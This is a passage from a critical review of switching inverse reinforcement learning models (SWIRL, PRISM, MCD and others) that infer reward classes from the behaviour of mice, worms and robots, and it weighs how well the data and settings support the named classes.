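The "water" map has a high reward at the port and the "home" map has one at node 0, the central junction where mice enter and leave. The "explore" map rewards places other than node 0. SWIRL was not given the locations of the port or the exit, but it could still find them easily because thirsty mice keep going to the port.

The name "home" may not fit every segment it is given to. Ke and colleagues note that mice also cross node 0 when moving from one half of the maze to the other. Some "home" segments could therefore show a mouse changing sides instead of leaving. The researchers also accept "home" segments that never reach node 0, since these may end at one of the two neighbouring nodes. This explanation is possible, but it makes the name harder to disprove.

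In the "explore" class, arriving at the port from elsewhere is still worth 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. For a mouse already there, leaving is worth 1.0 and staying 0.4. The researchers link this preference to the 90-second wait. But if every step in the data is a move to a new node, a mouse at the port always leaves at the next step, so the model would learn the same preference even without the wait.

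The published maps also exaggerate how distinct the classes are, because the researchers rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1. A map with weak preferences gets the same darkest shade as one with strong preferences.

The timing of the segments is better evidence. In an example trajectory from the held-out data, visits to the port come near the end of "water" segments, and visits to node 0 typically come at the end of "home" segments. The three simpler versions switched back and forth more quickly and produced "water" segments without a visit to the port. The researchers conclude that mice are unlikely to change their decisions quickly. A count over all held-out trajectories would be more convincing than one example. It could compare the share of "water" segments that end at the port with the share expected if the same segments started at random times.

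### More classes, longer memory and repeated fits

Ke and colleagues say in their main text that three classes fit best, but their appendix reports that the full version's held-out score levelled off only beyond four. They kept three "for simplicity" because the fourth class mostly split "explore" into two classes with similar reward maps. "Water" and "home" remained when the fourth class was added, which is a modest sign that they are stable. The fit does not show whether "explore" should be one class or two.

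Letting rewards depend on the last two places rather than one changed the segments a lot. Extending this memory to three or four places raised the score further, with four doing best, but the segments and average reward maps stayed close to those from two places. The classes are therefore stable once the model includes some direction of travel, although the main results don't use the version that predicts best.

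The researchers fitted each version ten times and drew the held-out scores as box plots. The plots mark a score as an outlier if it lies outside the middle half of the scores by more than 1.5 times the width of that half. If the middle half ran from −0.74 to −0.72, a fit scoring below −0.77 would be an outlier. Outliers are still included when the box is calculated. The plots show how much the scores varied, but not whether the ten fits put the same stretches of behaviour in the same classes. Simulations by Snoswell and colleagues showed that fits with similar scores can group behaviour differently.

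### A recurrent network that assigns the classes

PRISM, which Sheng and colleagues published in May 2026, replaces the switching probabilities with a recurrent neural network. The network processes the trajectory one step at a time, keeps a running summary, and gives each class a weight. The summary can in principle reflect something that builds up slowly, such as the time since the mouse last drank, without the researchers deciding how many past steps to include.

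The E step multiplies the network's weight for each class by the probability of the recorded action under that class, then rescales the results to add up to one:

wₖ = fₖ π(aₜ | sₜ, k) / Σⱼ fⱼ π(aₜ | sₜ, j)

Here fₖ is the network's weight for class k. The M step trains the network to reproduce these values and refits each reward function with the solver that Zhu and colleagues used. For the labyrinth, the researchers added two penalties on changes in the network's weights from one step to the next.

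The PRISM paper first tests the method on a simulated agent whose probability of giving up on its goal rises by 0.15 with each barrier it hits, up to 0.9. The paper reports that PRISM recovered the rewards best under both the "goal" and the "abandon" intention. Its table supports this only for "abandon", where the error was 5.60 for PRISM, 6.12 for the earlier switching model and 6.74 for a single-reward model. For "goal", the single-reward model had the smallest error, at 2.06 against 2.40 for PRISM.

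On the mouse data, PRISM's held-out log-likelihood was −0.65 per step, compared with −0.73 for SWIRL. PRISM's recovered policies look much like SWIRL's. Under "water", the most probable moves lead from the entrance to the port. Under "home", they lead towards the entrance, and under "explore", they have no common destination.

Sheng and colleagues compared four settings, from no penalty to both, and report that using both produced coherent segments whose boundaries match visits to the port and to node 0. How long a mouse appears to keep one intention therefore depends partly on the penalty weights the researchers set (2.22 and 1.48).

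### A score that may use the answer

The comparison between −0.65 and −0.73 is fair only if both models predict each action before seeing it. SWIRL does, because Ke and colleagues compute its score with the forward pass, which weights the classes by the behaviour so far and only then uses the next action.

PRISM's network receives the current location and action together, so its weights for a step can depend on the action that the classes are supposed to predict. Sheng and colleagues give no separate formula for the held-out score, but if they computed it from these weights in the natural way, as log Σₖ fₖ π(aₜ | sₜ, k), it is not a true log-likelihood.

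Suppose a mouse turns left or right at random, and a model has two classes, one that goes left with probability 0.9 and one that goes right with probability 0.9. If the model sets the class weights before the turn, it does best by giving each class a weight of 0.5. Either turn then has probability 0.5, for a log-likelihood of −0.69. A network that receives the turn as input can instead put all its weight on the class that favours that turn, which raises the log-likelihood to −0.11. But the probabilities it gives the two turns then add up to 1.8 instead of 1. With four classes, one for each action, such a network could reach a perfect log-likelihood of 0 on a mouse that moves at random.

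Training pushes the network this way because the targets it learns to reproduce already reflect how well each class explains the action. If one class gives a left turn a probability of 0.6 and the other gives it 0.4, a network that starts with equal weights and copies its targets exactly will give the first class a weight of 0.60 after one round, 0.69 after two and 0.98 after ten.

The problem may be smaller in practice, for two reasons. The penalties discourage the network from changing its weights at every step, so it cannot follow each turn freely. The researchers also tried a variant in which the next class depends on the previous class and the previous step's observation, and they report a comparable log-likelihood. They give no figures for this variant and say that its reward maps were less interpretable. Refitting the network with the previous action in place of the present one would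 show how much of the 0.08 advantage remains.

Rosenberg and colleagues' best models of the mice's choices, which contain no reward functions, left about 1.24 bits of uncertainty per decision. Neither group compared its own model with them. Converted from natural logarithms to bits, PRISM's score is 0.94 bits per step and SWIRL's is 1.05. These scores may be lower because they include dead ends, where a mouse can only turn back and the step is trivial to predict. If such steps make up a quarter of the total and the 1.24 figure leaves them out, the older models would average 0.93 bits over all steps, about the same as PRISM. A direct comparison on the same steps would show whether models with several reward functions predict the mice's choices better than models of turning habits do.

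### Three classes out of six

Sheng and colleagues fitted PRISM with one to six classes. Each extra class raised the held-out score.

| Classes | Held-out log-likelihood | Gain from the last class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −0.871 | |
| 2 | −0.760 | 0.110 |
| 3 | −0.646 | 0.114 |
| 4 | −0.587 | 0.059 |
| 5 | −0.546 | 0.041 |
| 6 | −0.521 | 0.024 |

They describe a plateau that begins at four classes, but although the gains shrink, the fourth, fifth and sixth classes together add 0.125, more than the third class did. They also chose three because of the two known events in the maze and because SWIRL uses three classes. Those reasons are sensible for a comparison, but they mean that the agreement on three classes is partly a result of that choice. If the network uses the present action, the scores are also a poor guide to the number of classes, because every extra class gives the network another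 way to match the action.

The same pattern appears in PRISM's other real dataset, in which people steered a robot arm by remote control. The researchers grouped the camera images into 2,048 states and the arm's movements into 32 actions, and did not penalize changes of class. The score rose from −2.52 with one class to −0.82 with six and was still climbing. They presented four classes, which they named approach or depart, grasp, carry and idle, because with five or more the segments became too short to interpret. "Grasp" means that the gripper is closing, so this class may describe a kind of movement more than a goal.

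On the mouse data, the choice of network could also make a large difference. With three classes, a version with a different kind of recurrent network, an LSTM, scored −0.627, a little better than the default. A three-class version with a Transformer, a network that can relate any step to any other, scored −0.87067, no real improvement on the −0.87071 of a single reward, even though it had eight passes of training per round instead of one and access to the same places and actions. Most likely, its classes never became distinct, as happens when EM starts from nearly identical classes. PRISM's three classes therefore depend on the choice of network, which has nothing to do with what mice want.

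Sheng and colleagues also write that PRISM's three classes match those that both dynamic IRL and SWIRL found in the same data. SWIRL did find these three, but dynamic IRL found only water and home in the restricted mice. Its "explore" map came from the unrestricted mice, which PRISM did not use. The labyrinth comparison supports the claim of a higher held-out score only against SWIRL, because it leaves out dynamic IRL.

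### Reference maps taken from SWIRL

Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025) directly compared reward maps from several methods in *Learning Task-Agnostic Skill Bases to Uncover Motor Primitives in Animal Behavior*. In a later version of the paper, titled *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling*, they call their method MCD. The method first learns a set of "motifs", patterns of movement that the maze makes possible, and then represents each reward as a weighted sum of motifs.

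Wang and colleagues used SWIRL, not MCD, to divide the labyrinth trajectories into water-seeking, home-seeking and exploration. They then used MCD to fit one reward to each class, with 127 motifs for 127 nodes, so the motifs hardly restrict what the rewards can look like.

MCD's developers judged its result against SWIRL's reward maps, which they call "effective ground truth" because the policies those rewards produce closely match the mice's behaviour. But many different rewards produce the same policy, so this match does not show that the maps are correct. The comparison is also not independent, because Jiyi Wang, Jingyang Ke and Anqi Wu worked on both models, and MCD's segments and reference maps come from the same fit.

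As a further check, they drew a "perfect" set of maps by hand. The water map is 1 at the port and 0 elsewhere, the home map is 1 at home and 0 elsewhere, and the exploration map is 0.3 everywhere. MCD's and SWIRL's maps each had a correlation of about 0.4 with this set. That correlation must pool the three maps, since a map with the same value everywhere has no correlation of its own. For a water map alone, 0.4 would be better than it sounds, because it would put the port about 4.5 standard deviations above the average node.

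Wang and colleagues infer from the two similar correlations that MCD recovered the main part of SWIRL's maps, but this does not follow, because two sets of maps that each have a correlation of 0.4 with a third can have any correlation with each other from −0.68 to 1. The relevant evidence is the direct comparison of MCD's maps with SWIRL's, which Wang and colleagues describe as a strong alignment, showing the values only in a figure.

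When the existing method IQ-Learn was applied to SWIRL's segments, its maps agreed less well with both SWIRL's maps and the hand-drawn ones. The choice of reward solver therefore changes the map even when the classes are fixed. Dynamic IRL agreed with SWIRL's maps better than MCD did, even though it used the selected short runs rather than SWIRL's segments. The researchers take this agreement as external validation of the reference maps.

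The agreement between the two models supports the peaks at the port and at home, because the models differ in their rewards, their treatment of time and their data. The support for exploration is weaker. The dynamic IRL fit here has a third map, labelled "exploration", but its weight stays low throughout the run, so the behaviour provides little evidence about it. The original three-map fit had a second water map instead.

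### The labyrinth models side by side

| Model | Mice | Data | K | Classes | Reason for K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dynamic IRL | Restricted | 200 selected runs | 2 | Water, home | Held-out score and interpretability |
| Dynamic IRL | Unrestricted | 207 selected runs | 2 | Explore, home | Held-out score and interpretability |
| Zhu and colleagues | Restricted | The same 200 runs | 2 | Thirsty, tired | Bayesian information criterion |
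| Zhu and colleagues | Unrestricted | The same 207 runs | 2 | Exploring, tired | Bayesian information criterion |
| Jha and colleagues | Restricted, each mouse separately | About 15,000 decisions per mouse | 3 | Water and two others that vary between mice | Held-out score levelled off |
| SWIRL | Restricted | 238 trajectories of 500 steps | 3 | Water, home, explore | Simplicity, though the score levelled off only beyond four |
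| PRISM | Restricted | 238 trajectories of 500 steps | 3 | Water, home, explore | Two known events, smaller gains after three, comparison with SWIRL |
| MCD | Restricted | Segments from SWIRL | 3 | Water, home, explore | Taken from SWIRL |

Zhu et al. and Ke et al. ran ten repeated fits each, while Sheng et al. used three random seeds when comparing numbers of classes.

A "water" class, though its name varies, appears in every fit to water-restricted mice, whether the fit used short runs or whole recordings, pooled or individual mice, and two or three classes. No other class in the labyrinth has this much support. "Home" appears in every pooled fit, but some of the mice that Jha and colleagues fitted separately had no class for it.

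The models share the label "explore" but mostly use it for different things. In dynamic IRL it is a map with a peak near the entrance, in the model of Zhu and colleagues it describes the start of a short visit by a mouse that isn't thirsty, and in SWIRL it covers most of the maze and splits in two when the model allows it. The label may well cover several kinds of behaviour that have little in common except that the mouse is heading for neither the port nor the exit.

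These agreements are weaker evidence than so many rows would normally provide. All the fits to restricted mice use the same ten animals on the same kind of night, with the port at the same dead end. If something was unusual about these mice or this maze, every model would reproduce it. The models are also not independent. PRISM divides the recordings using SWIRL's method and bases its number of classes partly on SWIRL's, and MCD uses SWIRL's classes.

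The researchers also knew in advance where thirsty mice would go, because Rosenberg and colleagues had already shown, without any reward model, that the mice ran straight to the water port. Recovering a "water" class confirms that the methods can find a strong, known goal, but it is much weaker evidence that they would find an unknown one. The models differ most on "explore", the only class without a known destination.

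A replication would need new mice, preferably with the water port at another dead end, and a model fitted from scratch with the number of classes fixed beforehand. The existing data allow part of this test, because neither SWIRL's nor PRISM's labyrinth results include the mice with unrestricted water. If the classes are named accurately, a fit to those animals' whole recordings should still produce "home" and "explore" classes but no "water" class.

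## Mice choosing, hunting and moving freely

The best-supported class in the labyrinth led to a water port whose position the researchers knew. Researchers have also fitted switching models to the behaviour of mice that chose between two water spouts, wandered around an empty arena or hunted crickets. The spout and arena experiments have no map on which a goal could appear as a peak, so support for a class has to come from other evidence. For the mice in the arena, it could come from recordings of dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain that carries signals about reward.

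### Choosing between two spouts

The spout task comes from *FreiBox* (De La Crompe, Schneck and colleagues, 2023), which describes an apparatus for recording brain activity in freely moving mice. A mouse starts a trial with a nose poke, walks through a gate and licks one of two spouts. One spout gives water every time and the other never does. Once the mouse is choosing well, the water moves to the other spout. (*FreiBox* sets the threshold at 70% correct over 15 trials, while Zhu and colleagues report 75% and a minimum of 20 trials.)

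Zhu and colleagues fitted hierarchical inverse Q-learning, their switching model, to 64 sessions from nine thirsty mice, with about 87 trials per session. The state is the mouse's choices and their outcomes in the last three trials, giving 64 possible states. Longer histories predicted held-out trials less well, probably because each extra trial multiplies the number of states by four.

They used three classes, although the Bayesian information criterion also allowed two.

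| Class | After a correct choice | After an error | Share of choices correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Exploitation" | Stays | Switches | 86% |
| "Disengaged" | Stays | Stays or switches about equally often | 64% |
| "Exploration" | Switches | Switches | 56% |

"Exploration" occurs mostly just after the water has moved and lasts only a few trials. The other two classes can persist for longer.

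The nine mice had similar classes, but this is weaker evidence than nine independent fits would be. Zhu and colleagues first fitted the model to all the mice together, then started each animal's own fit from that result, which saved them from matching up the classes afterwards. Three classes with 64 states each have 192 choice probabilities, and a typical mouse supplied about 620 trials, or roughly three per probability. With so little data, each mouse's fit may well stay close to the shared result it started from.

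### Accuracy as a check on the classes

Zhu and colleagues cite the differences in accuracy as a sign that the classes are distinct, but in this task accuracy is nearly the same information the model used to sort the trials. Only one spout gives water, and it rarely changes, so the right choice is almost always to stay after a correct choice and switch after an error, which is the "exploitation" policy. A mouse that leaves a spout where it has just found water will almost always make an error, and the model will tend to assign that trial to "exploration". A mouse that switched on every trial would be right about half the time, close to the 56% in the table.

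In another check, Zhu and colleagues found that the more probable "exploitation" was at the end of one block of trials, the more probable "exploration" was at the start of the next. They conclude that "exploration" is a deliberate strategy of engaged mice that understand the task.

An ordinary learning model with a single goal could produce the same pattern. Suppose a mouse keeps a running value for each spout and, after each try, moves that spout's value halfway towards the outcome, which is 1 for water and 0 for none. After a long run of success, the old spout has a value of 1 and the new one 0. The water then moves to the new spout. The mouse tries the old spout once more, finds nothing, and lowers its value to 0.5. If the mouse then finds water at the new spout, that spout's value rises to 0.5. Because the two values are now equal, the mouse returns to the old spout half the time, despite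 having just been rewarded at the new one. Zhu and colleagues' model would classify that return as "exploration".

If the old spout had been worth only 0.6 before the change, it would now be worth 0.3, and the mouse would return less often. Stronger exploitation before the change would therefore lead to more apparent exploration after it. A state that covers three trials can't represent a value built up over 20, so the switching model may need an extra class to describe this effect.

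Zhu and colleagues used a learning model of this kind, in which old values also fade, as a baseline for prediction. In their text, though, they compare the multi-class fits only with the single-class fit. A sharper test would simulate mice from the learning model and fit three classes to the simulated choices. If "exploration" appeared there too, a separate goal would not be needed to explain it.

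So far, only behavioural evidence supports the three classes. Recordings from the apparatus could add neural evidence, for example if brain activity differs between "exploitation" and "exploration" trials on which the mouse had the same recent history and made the same choice.

### Mice in an empty arena

Ke and colleagues applied SWIRL, the switching model from the previous section, to mice that moved around an arena with no task and no reward. A depth camera filmed the mice, and a program called MoSeq divided their movements into short recurring types, such as grooming and sniffing. The analysis used 159 trajectories of 300 steps each, with nine movement types. The state is the mouse's current movement, and the action is its next movement.

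In the labyrinth, an action takes the mouse to another place, and the reward can depend on places alone. In the arena, choosing an action and arriving in the next state are the same event, and every pair of movements has its own reward, so each class amounts to a table of the probabilities that one movement follows another. Ke and colleagues explain that, in such a setting, SWIRL without history reduces to a standard model that switches between such tables and has no reward functions. The held-out score therefore tests the division into classes but not the rewards, as with Zhu and colleagues' model in the labyrinth.

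They chose five classes because the held-out score levelled off there. But five was also the largest number they tried, so the scores can't show whether a sixth class would have helped.

Two of the five classes give a high reward for starting a pause and a low reward for ending one. These classes become more common as a recording goes on, which Ke and colleagues link to mice naturally becoming less active. Because the strength of this reward pattern can't be inferred from behaviour, the pattern is weak evidence that the mice calmed down, though they may well have. With their discount factor of 0.95, adding 0.95 to the reward for every move into a pause and subtracting 1 from the reward for every move out of it would leave the mouse's behaviour unchanged. This is potential shaping, as in the example of the driver and the village in the first section.

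The transition probabilities don't have this problem. If mice in these two classes start pauses more often than mice in the other three, the tables will show it directly. Counting the pauses in each minute, which requires no reward model, would also show whether the mice became less active.

An earlier study of these recordings had found that a discount factor of 0.7 worked best, so Ke and colleagues refitted the model with that value and got very similar results. This is useful evidence that the results are stable, but it covers only one of several settings.

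The nine movement types also come from a model. Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025) argue that dividing behaviour into discrete types oversimplifies it. *Learning Task-Agnostic Motifs to Capture the Continuous Nature of Animal Behavior*, their other version of the paper on MCD, describes free movement as a mixture of motifs whose proportions change continuously. It shows inferred rewards only for experiments with discrete places, so we can't tell from it whether the five classes would still be found without the nine movement types.

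*Why is my mouse doing that?* (2026) introduces shMoSeq, the Datta Lab's extension of its MoSeq method to longer behavioural states, which last from seconds to minutes. Comparing these states with SWIRL's five classes on the same recordings would show how closely the two methods match on when behaviour changes. A close match would support the boundaries between SWIRL's classes, but not the rewards SWIRL assigns to them.

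### Two readings of the same failure

In the labyrinth, SWIRL predicted behaviour better when the reward also depended on where the mouse had just been, but in the arena, adding the previous movement consistently lowered the held-out score. Ke and colleagues offer two explanations for this.

One is that preprocessing merged repeated movements, so a mouse that sniffs for ten time steps and then runs appears in the data as "sniff, run". This removes information about how long each movement lasted. If mice usually stop sniffing after about ten steps, the recent past would help to predict the end of sniffing in the original record, but not in the merged one.

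The other explanation is that the mice's choices in the arena really depend only on their current movement. Ke and colleagues therefore present SWIRL as a tool for testing whether behaviour depends on history.

These two readings conflict. The result can show that the mice ignored their history only if merging left enough of that history in the data for a fair test, and in that case merging can't explain the result. Refitting the model to the unmerged record would help to decide between the two readings. If history improved the predictions there, the preprocessing would explain the original result.

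Merging also doesn't explain why the score fell. Useless information should leave the score about the same unless the model starts fitting noise, which the larger model can do more easily because it has many more rewards to estimate. Nine movement types without repeats allow 72 moves from one type to another, so five classes have 360 rewards. If each reward also depends on the movement before, there are 2,880. The whole dataset has 47,700 steps, and many sequences of three movements must be rare. The extra noise could easily hide a real but small effect of history. A fairer test of whether history matters would let it adjust the rewards through only a few parameters.

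### What dopamine can confirm

The arena recordings include continuous dopamine measurements from the dorsolateral striatum, a deep brain region that helps select movements. Markowitz and colleagues, who published the recordings in 2023, found that a simulated agent rewarded with the mice's average dopamine levels reproduced the order of their movements. Markowitz also worked on SWIRL. SWIRL's fit does not use dopamine, so if a recovered reward matched the dopamine measurements, that would be evidence for the reward from outside the behavioural data.

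Ke and colleagues report correlations of 0.40, 0.04, 0.18, 0.48 and 0.27 between dopamine and the rewards of the five classes. The rewards therefore account for at most 23% of the variation in dopamine, and as little as 0.2%. If each correlation covers the 72 possible moves, values beyond 0.23 in either direction would occur by chance in about one test in 20. Allowing for five tests raises the threshold to about 0.30. By that standard, only the two classes with correlations of 0.40 and 0.48 have a detectable relation to dopamine.

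The correlations also depend on which of many equivalent rewards the fit settled on. Potential shaping leaves nine free numbers in each class, one per movement type, and changing them alters the correlation but not the predicted behaviour. Even if dopamine were pure noise, unrelated to anything the mouse did, choosing those nine numbers to match it as closely as possible would give a correlation of about 0.3 on average. Ke and colleagues did not choose their rewards this way, but the example shows how much the correlation can change for reasons unrelated to the mice. A low correlation is also ambiguous, because an equivalent reward might match dopamine better.

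A useful, simpler baseline would be to correlate dopamine with the logarithm of each move's probability in each class. By the formula of Cao and colleagues, these logarithms are themselves rewards that reproduce the behaviour. If they correlated with dopamine as well as SWIRL's rewards do, the result would show that dopamine is related to how often mice make each move, but it would not require the mice to have five sets of goals.

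Dopamine measurements would support the *division* into classes more directly if dopamine during the same move differed between classes in the direction the rewards predict. For instance, if switching from sniffing to running has a high reward in one class and a low one in another, dopamine during that switch should be higher in the first. The five published correlations do not test this, because a single set of dopamine averages could correlate with several different rewards.

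### One reward function with a spread

*Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2026) analysed the same kind of data with a model that had no switching. It used 159 sequences from the arena recordings, but with ten movement types instead of nine. Two of its three authors had worked on SWIRL.

Their starting point was that dopamine varies a lot even when a mouse makes the same move. They therefore gave each move a whole distribution of rewards, with an average, a spread and a lean to one side. The fit compares the distribution of total discounted reward under the recorded behaviour with the distribution under the model's own policy. If F(z) is the probability that the total falls below z, the mismatch is

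∫ max(0, F_recorded(z) − F_model(z)) dz

The mismatch is zero when, for every threshold z, the recorded behaviour is at least as likely as the model's policy to exceed z. The fit adjusts the rewards to make the mismatch small, while the policy is optimised to collect as much reward as possible.

The correlation between the average recovered reward and average dopamine was about 0.3. A version with a single fixed number per move did less well. In the switching model, the unweighted average of the five correlations was 0.27. The two results are not strictly comparable, since the movement types differ and the researchers may have averaged dopamine differently. Still, they give no sign that five reward functions match dopamine better than one. A proper test would fit both kinds of model to the same moves and compare how well they predict dopamine in recordings kept out of the fit.

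The distributional result has weaknesses. Wu and colleagues chose the family of distributions because they expected dopamine signals to lean to one side, so what they knew about dopamine had already shaped the model they compared with it. They cite earlier findings of a lean to the left, but report that the recorded distributions often lean to the right and have more than one peak, while the family they chose has only one.

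A modeller can also infer little about the spread of a reward from behaviour without assuming how the animal feels about risk. By default, the modelled animal tries to improve the average of its worst 5% of outcomes. In a simulated grid, this method recovered both the average and the spread of an uncertain reward, but the simulated agent was averse to risk, and nobody knows whether a mouse choosing between grooming and sniffing is too. Wu and colleagues say the reward they recover is compatible with the behaviour and their assumptions, but do not claim that it is the only such reward.

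### Hunting crickets and learning a cued maze

*Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior* (Jha, Shi and colleagues, October 2026) presents a general framework in which rewards can either switch or change gradually. It applies the framework to mice catching crickets and to mice learning a labyrinth in which cues guided them. Aditi Jha had worked on two of the labyrinth models, and the laboratory of co-author Sandeep Robert Datta develops MoSeq.

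In the cricket data, the model identified a small set of objectives that the mice switched between within a trial. In the labyrinth data, it tracked how the mice's rewards changed as they learned. The fitted models predicted held-out actions in both datasets and generated long stretches of simulated behaviour that reproduced key features of the real mice's performance.

Generated behaviour is a harder test than the held-out scores used in most of the mouse studies. When a model predicts one step at a time, it starts each prediction from where the real mouse was, so its errors do not accumulate, whereas a simulated mouse continues from wherever its own moves have taken it. If it turns away from the cricket slightly too often, most of its steps may still look right, but it will rarely catch it.

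A model that passes this test has captured much of the behaviour, but the objectives it infers may not be the mouse's own. A model that copies actions without any reward function might also pass, as might one with a single objective and a good description of the situation. A mouse that only wants to catch the cricket will search when it can't find it, run when the cricket is in sight and hold on once it has made contact, and these phases could look like three objectives. The evidence for switching would be stronger if a mouse behaved differently at different times even though the cricket was at the same distance and moving in the same way.

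Hunting allows a good outside check. An observer who hasn't seen the model's classes could mark on the video when a mouse approaches, loses or seizes a cricket. If the model's objectives changed at consistent points relative to these events, and did so in mice left out of the fit, this would be much better evidence for the objectives than names chosen after the fit.

The labyrinth result raises the question of whether the mouse's wants changed or only its knowledge. As a mouse learns where things are in a cued maze and what the cues mean, its choices will change even if it wants water just as much throughout. A model that assumes the mouse knows the whole maze from the start has to represent this learning as a change in reward. An experiment could separate the two by changing what the mouse wants after it has learned the maze, for instance by letting it drink its fill before it is tested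 again. The reward for water should then fall at once, while the mouse's knowledge of the cues stays the same.

### Worms with a known difference in feeding

Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018), in *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*, kept the worm *C. elegans* at a constant temperature, with or without food, and then put the worms on a plate that was warmer at one end. Fed worms move towards the temperature they were kept at, which they associate with food, and starved worms move away from it. The researchers fitted the two groups separately, so they knew each worm's class from its feeding and did not need the model to infer it.

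The fed worms used both the temperature and how fast it was changing. A model with both predicted their next states better than one with temperature alone (p = 0.0002). They combined two strategies, heading for the preferred temperature and moving along a line of constant temperature. The starved worms used only the temperature. Yamaguchi and colleagues also simulated worms from the fitted model, and the simulated worms gathered around the right temperature. The researchers ruled out random movement as the source of the two strategies, and found both again when they refitted the model to another strain that behaved normally on the plate.

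They then tested worms with defects in particular neurons and found that a pair of temperature-sensing neurons, called AFD, is essential for heading towards the preferred temperature. This is a stronger check than a correlation with dopamine, because the researchers altered the animal and saw which part of the recovered strategy changed. A similar experiment with mice in the arena could alter dopamine and test whether the recovered classes respond as their rewards predict.

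## How far the reward classes depend on data and settings

The table compares the main cases. "Preprocessing varied" covers changes to how researchers selected, grouped or coded the data. An independent check is information that the model did not receive.

| Case | K and how researchers set it | Data | Preprocessing varied | Independent check | Second dataset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
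| Simulator driver, Babeş-Vroman and colleagues | 6, by hand | One person, four styles | No | Prescribed styles | No |
| Singapore taxis, Nguyen and colleagues | 2, since a third class resembled another | 59 trips | No | No | No |
| Porto taxis, Snoswell and colleagues | 3, from a separate clustering | 1,000 trips per fit, eight fits | No | No | No |
| Highway traffic, Wang, Kong and colleagues | 3, from an earlier survey | 10,080 vehicles | No | No | No |
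| Lane changes, Likmeta and colleagues | 4, since extra classes resembled others | 500 drives, ten people | Yes, in a later paper | No | No |
| Twitter, Likmeta and colleagues | 3, unexplained | 14 accounts | No | Account types, looked up after the fit | No |
| Lake Como, Likmeta and colleagues | 5 periods, from the fit and known history | 65 years | No | Flood and drought dates, also used to set K | No |
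| Public goods games, Hausladen and colleagues | 2 per group, from fits to all players | 2,938 people | Yes, other groupings | Player types from earlier work | In part, four game lengths |
| Intersections, Shen and colleagues | One per goal marked on the map | 484 walks | No | Destinations, accuracy not reported | Yes, weights carried across intersections |
| Intensive care, Bovenzi and colleagues | 1, by design | 4,488 patients | Yes, share of stays kept | Deaths, no association | Sepsis patients, same database |
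| Labyrinth, selected runs, dynamic IRL and Zhu and colleagues | 2, by held-out score or Bayesian information criterion | 200 and 207 runs | No | Position of the port | No |
| Labyrinth, whole recordings, Ke and colleagues and Sheng and colleagues | 3, for simplicity and because of known events | 238 trajectories | Length of history only | Position of the port | No |
| Two spouts, Zhu and colleagues | 3, for interpretability | 64 sessions | Length of history only | No | No |
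| Arena, Ke and colleagues | 5, the most they tried | 159 trajectories | Length of history only | Dopamine, weak correlations | No |

Shen and colleagues tested their weights in new places, but they did not fit new classes there and match them with the old ones. The work on public goods games comes closest to doing this. Free riders and consistent cooperators reappeared when games of four different lengths were clustered separately, though the clustering was done before any reward model was fitted.

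### Selecting and cutting trajectories

A mixture model separates classes most easily when few trajectories lie between them. If researchers keep trajectories because they resemble one another, they discard the ones in between and may create the gap that the model then finds. They also lose evidence of any goal that animals pursue in varied ways, as with exploration in the selected labyrinth runs. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* raises the concern that such curation would introduce bias and distort the natural statistics of behaviour.

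The segments in that paper have a different problem. Its "exploration" class is whatever remains after directed walks to the port and the exit are removed, so its reward map averages over unlike behaviours and changes whenever the boundaries of the other classes change.

Cutting behaviour into trajectories can also create classes. Suppose a mouse always walks to the port and then home. If each round trip is one trajectory, a mixture model needs only one class. If the researchers cut the trips at the port, the same model will find an outbound class and a homebound class. A limit on trajectory length can remove a class. Snoswell and colleagues trained their models on taxi paths of at most 300 road segments, so the models could not find a style that drivers adopt only on longer trips.

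### Choosing features

Missing information can look like a difference in goals, as the hypotension data showed most clearly, and an extra class can absorb it.

Coarse coding of states has the same effect. Sheng and colleagues converted camera images from the robot-arm videos into states with two kinds of image encoder, SigLIP2 and DINOv2. SigLIP2 often gave visibly different images the same state, with 11.8 revisits per state on average, compared with 7.1 for the smallest version of DINOv2. If the gripper should open in one image and close in another, but both images share a state, the model can only treat the two actions as noise or assign them to separate classes. They used DINOv2, which also predicted held-out actions better in every comparison.

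Detailed features can split behaviour that has a single goal into several classes. In *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026) grouped simulated robot movements by similarity before learning a reward for each group. A robot arm had six built-in behaviours, but the method found 12 groups because the arm could reach with its elbow bent either way. The true reward depended only on the distance from the fingertip to the target. Mone and colleagues reasonably count the extra groups as a discovery about strategy, but a researcher who read the groups as goals would count 12 goals instead of six.

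### Setting the number of classes

Fitting too few classes forces at least one class to cover two kinds of behaviour with a compromise reward that may describe neither, while fitting too many splits a real class.

Mone and colleagues tested the effect of using too few or too many classes on robots whose true classes they knew. They used the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones. For a pushing robot with six kinds of behaviour, k-means clustering scored 1.00 with six clusters, 0.48 with three and 0.75 with twelve. Ess-InfoGAIL, a method that learns classes and rewards together, was more sensitive to the number of classes. For a hopping robot with three kinds of behaviour, it scored 1.00 with three classes, 0.36 with six and 0.13 with twelve.

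### Starting the fit

EM can get stuck with one real class split and two others merged, even when the number of classes is right. If a model has three classes for three kinds of driver, for example, two classes may start near the first kind and divide it between them, while the third class covers both other kinds. The clearest evidence that starting points matter comes from the simulated grid of Snoswell and colleagues.

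Starting each individual's fit from a pooled fit can also create a class. A mouse that never explores can end up with an exploration class that comes from the other animals' data, especially if there is little data for that mouse, as in the spout experiment. Refitting each mouse from random starts, and matching the classes across mice only afterwards, would show how much of the similarity between animals comes from the shared start.

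### Assuming how rational the agent is

The example of the imaginary shoppers in the section on pedestrians showed that a model can infer different rewards for people who differ only in consistency. This can also happen with people who differ only in patience, if the model gives everyone the same discount factor.

If a modeller assumes the same discount factor for everyone, people who differ only in patience can look like members of different reward classes. Suppose two people can each take a reward of 1 now or wait three steps for a reward of 2, and both choose by softmax with β = 1. The first person has a discount factor of 0.9, so the delayed reward is worth 1.46 now and the probability of waiting is 0.61. The second has a discount factor of 0.5, so the delayed reward is worth 0.25 now and the probability of waiting is 0.32. A modeller who assumes 0.9 for both will conclude that the second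 person values the delayed reward at 0.34 before discounting, instead of 2.

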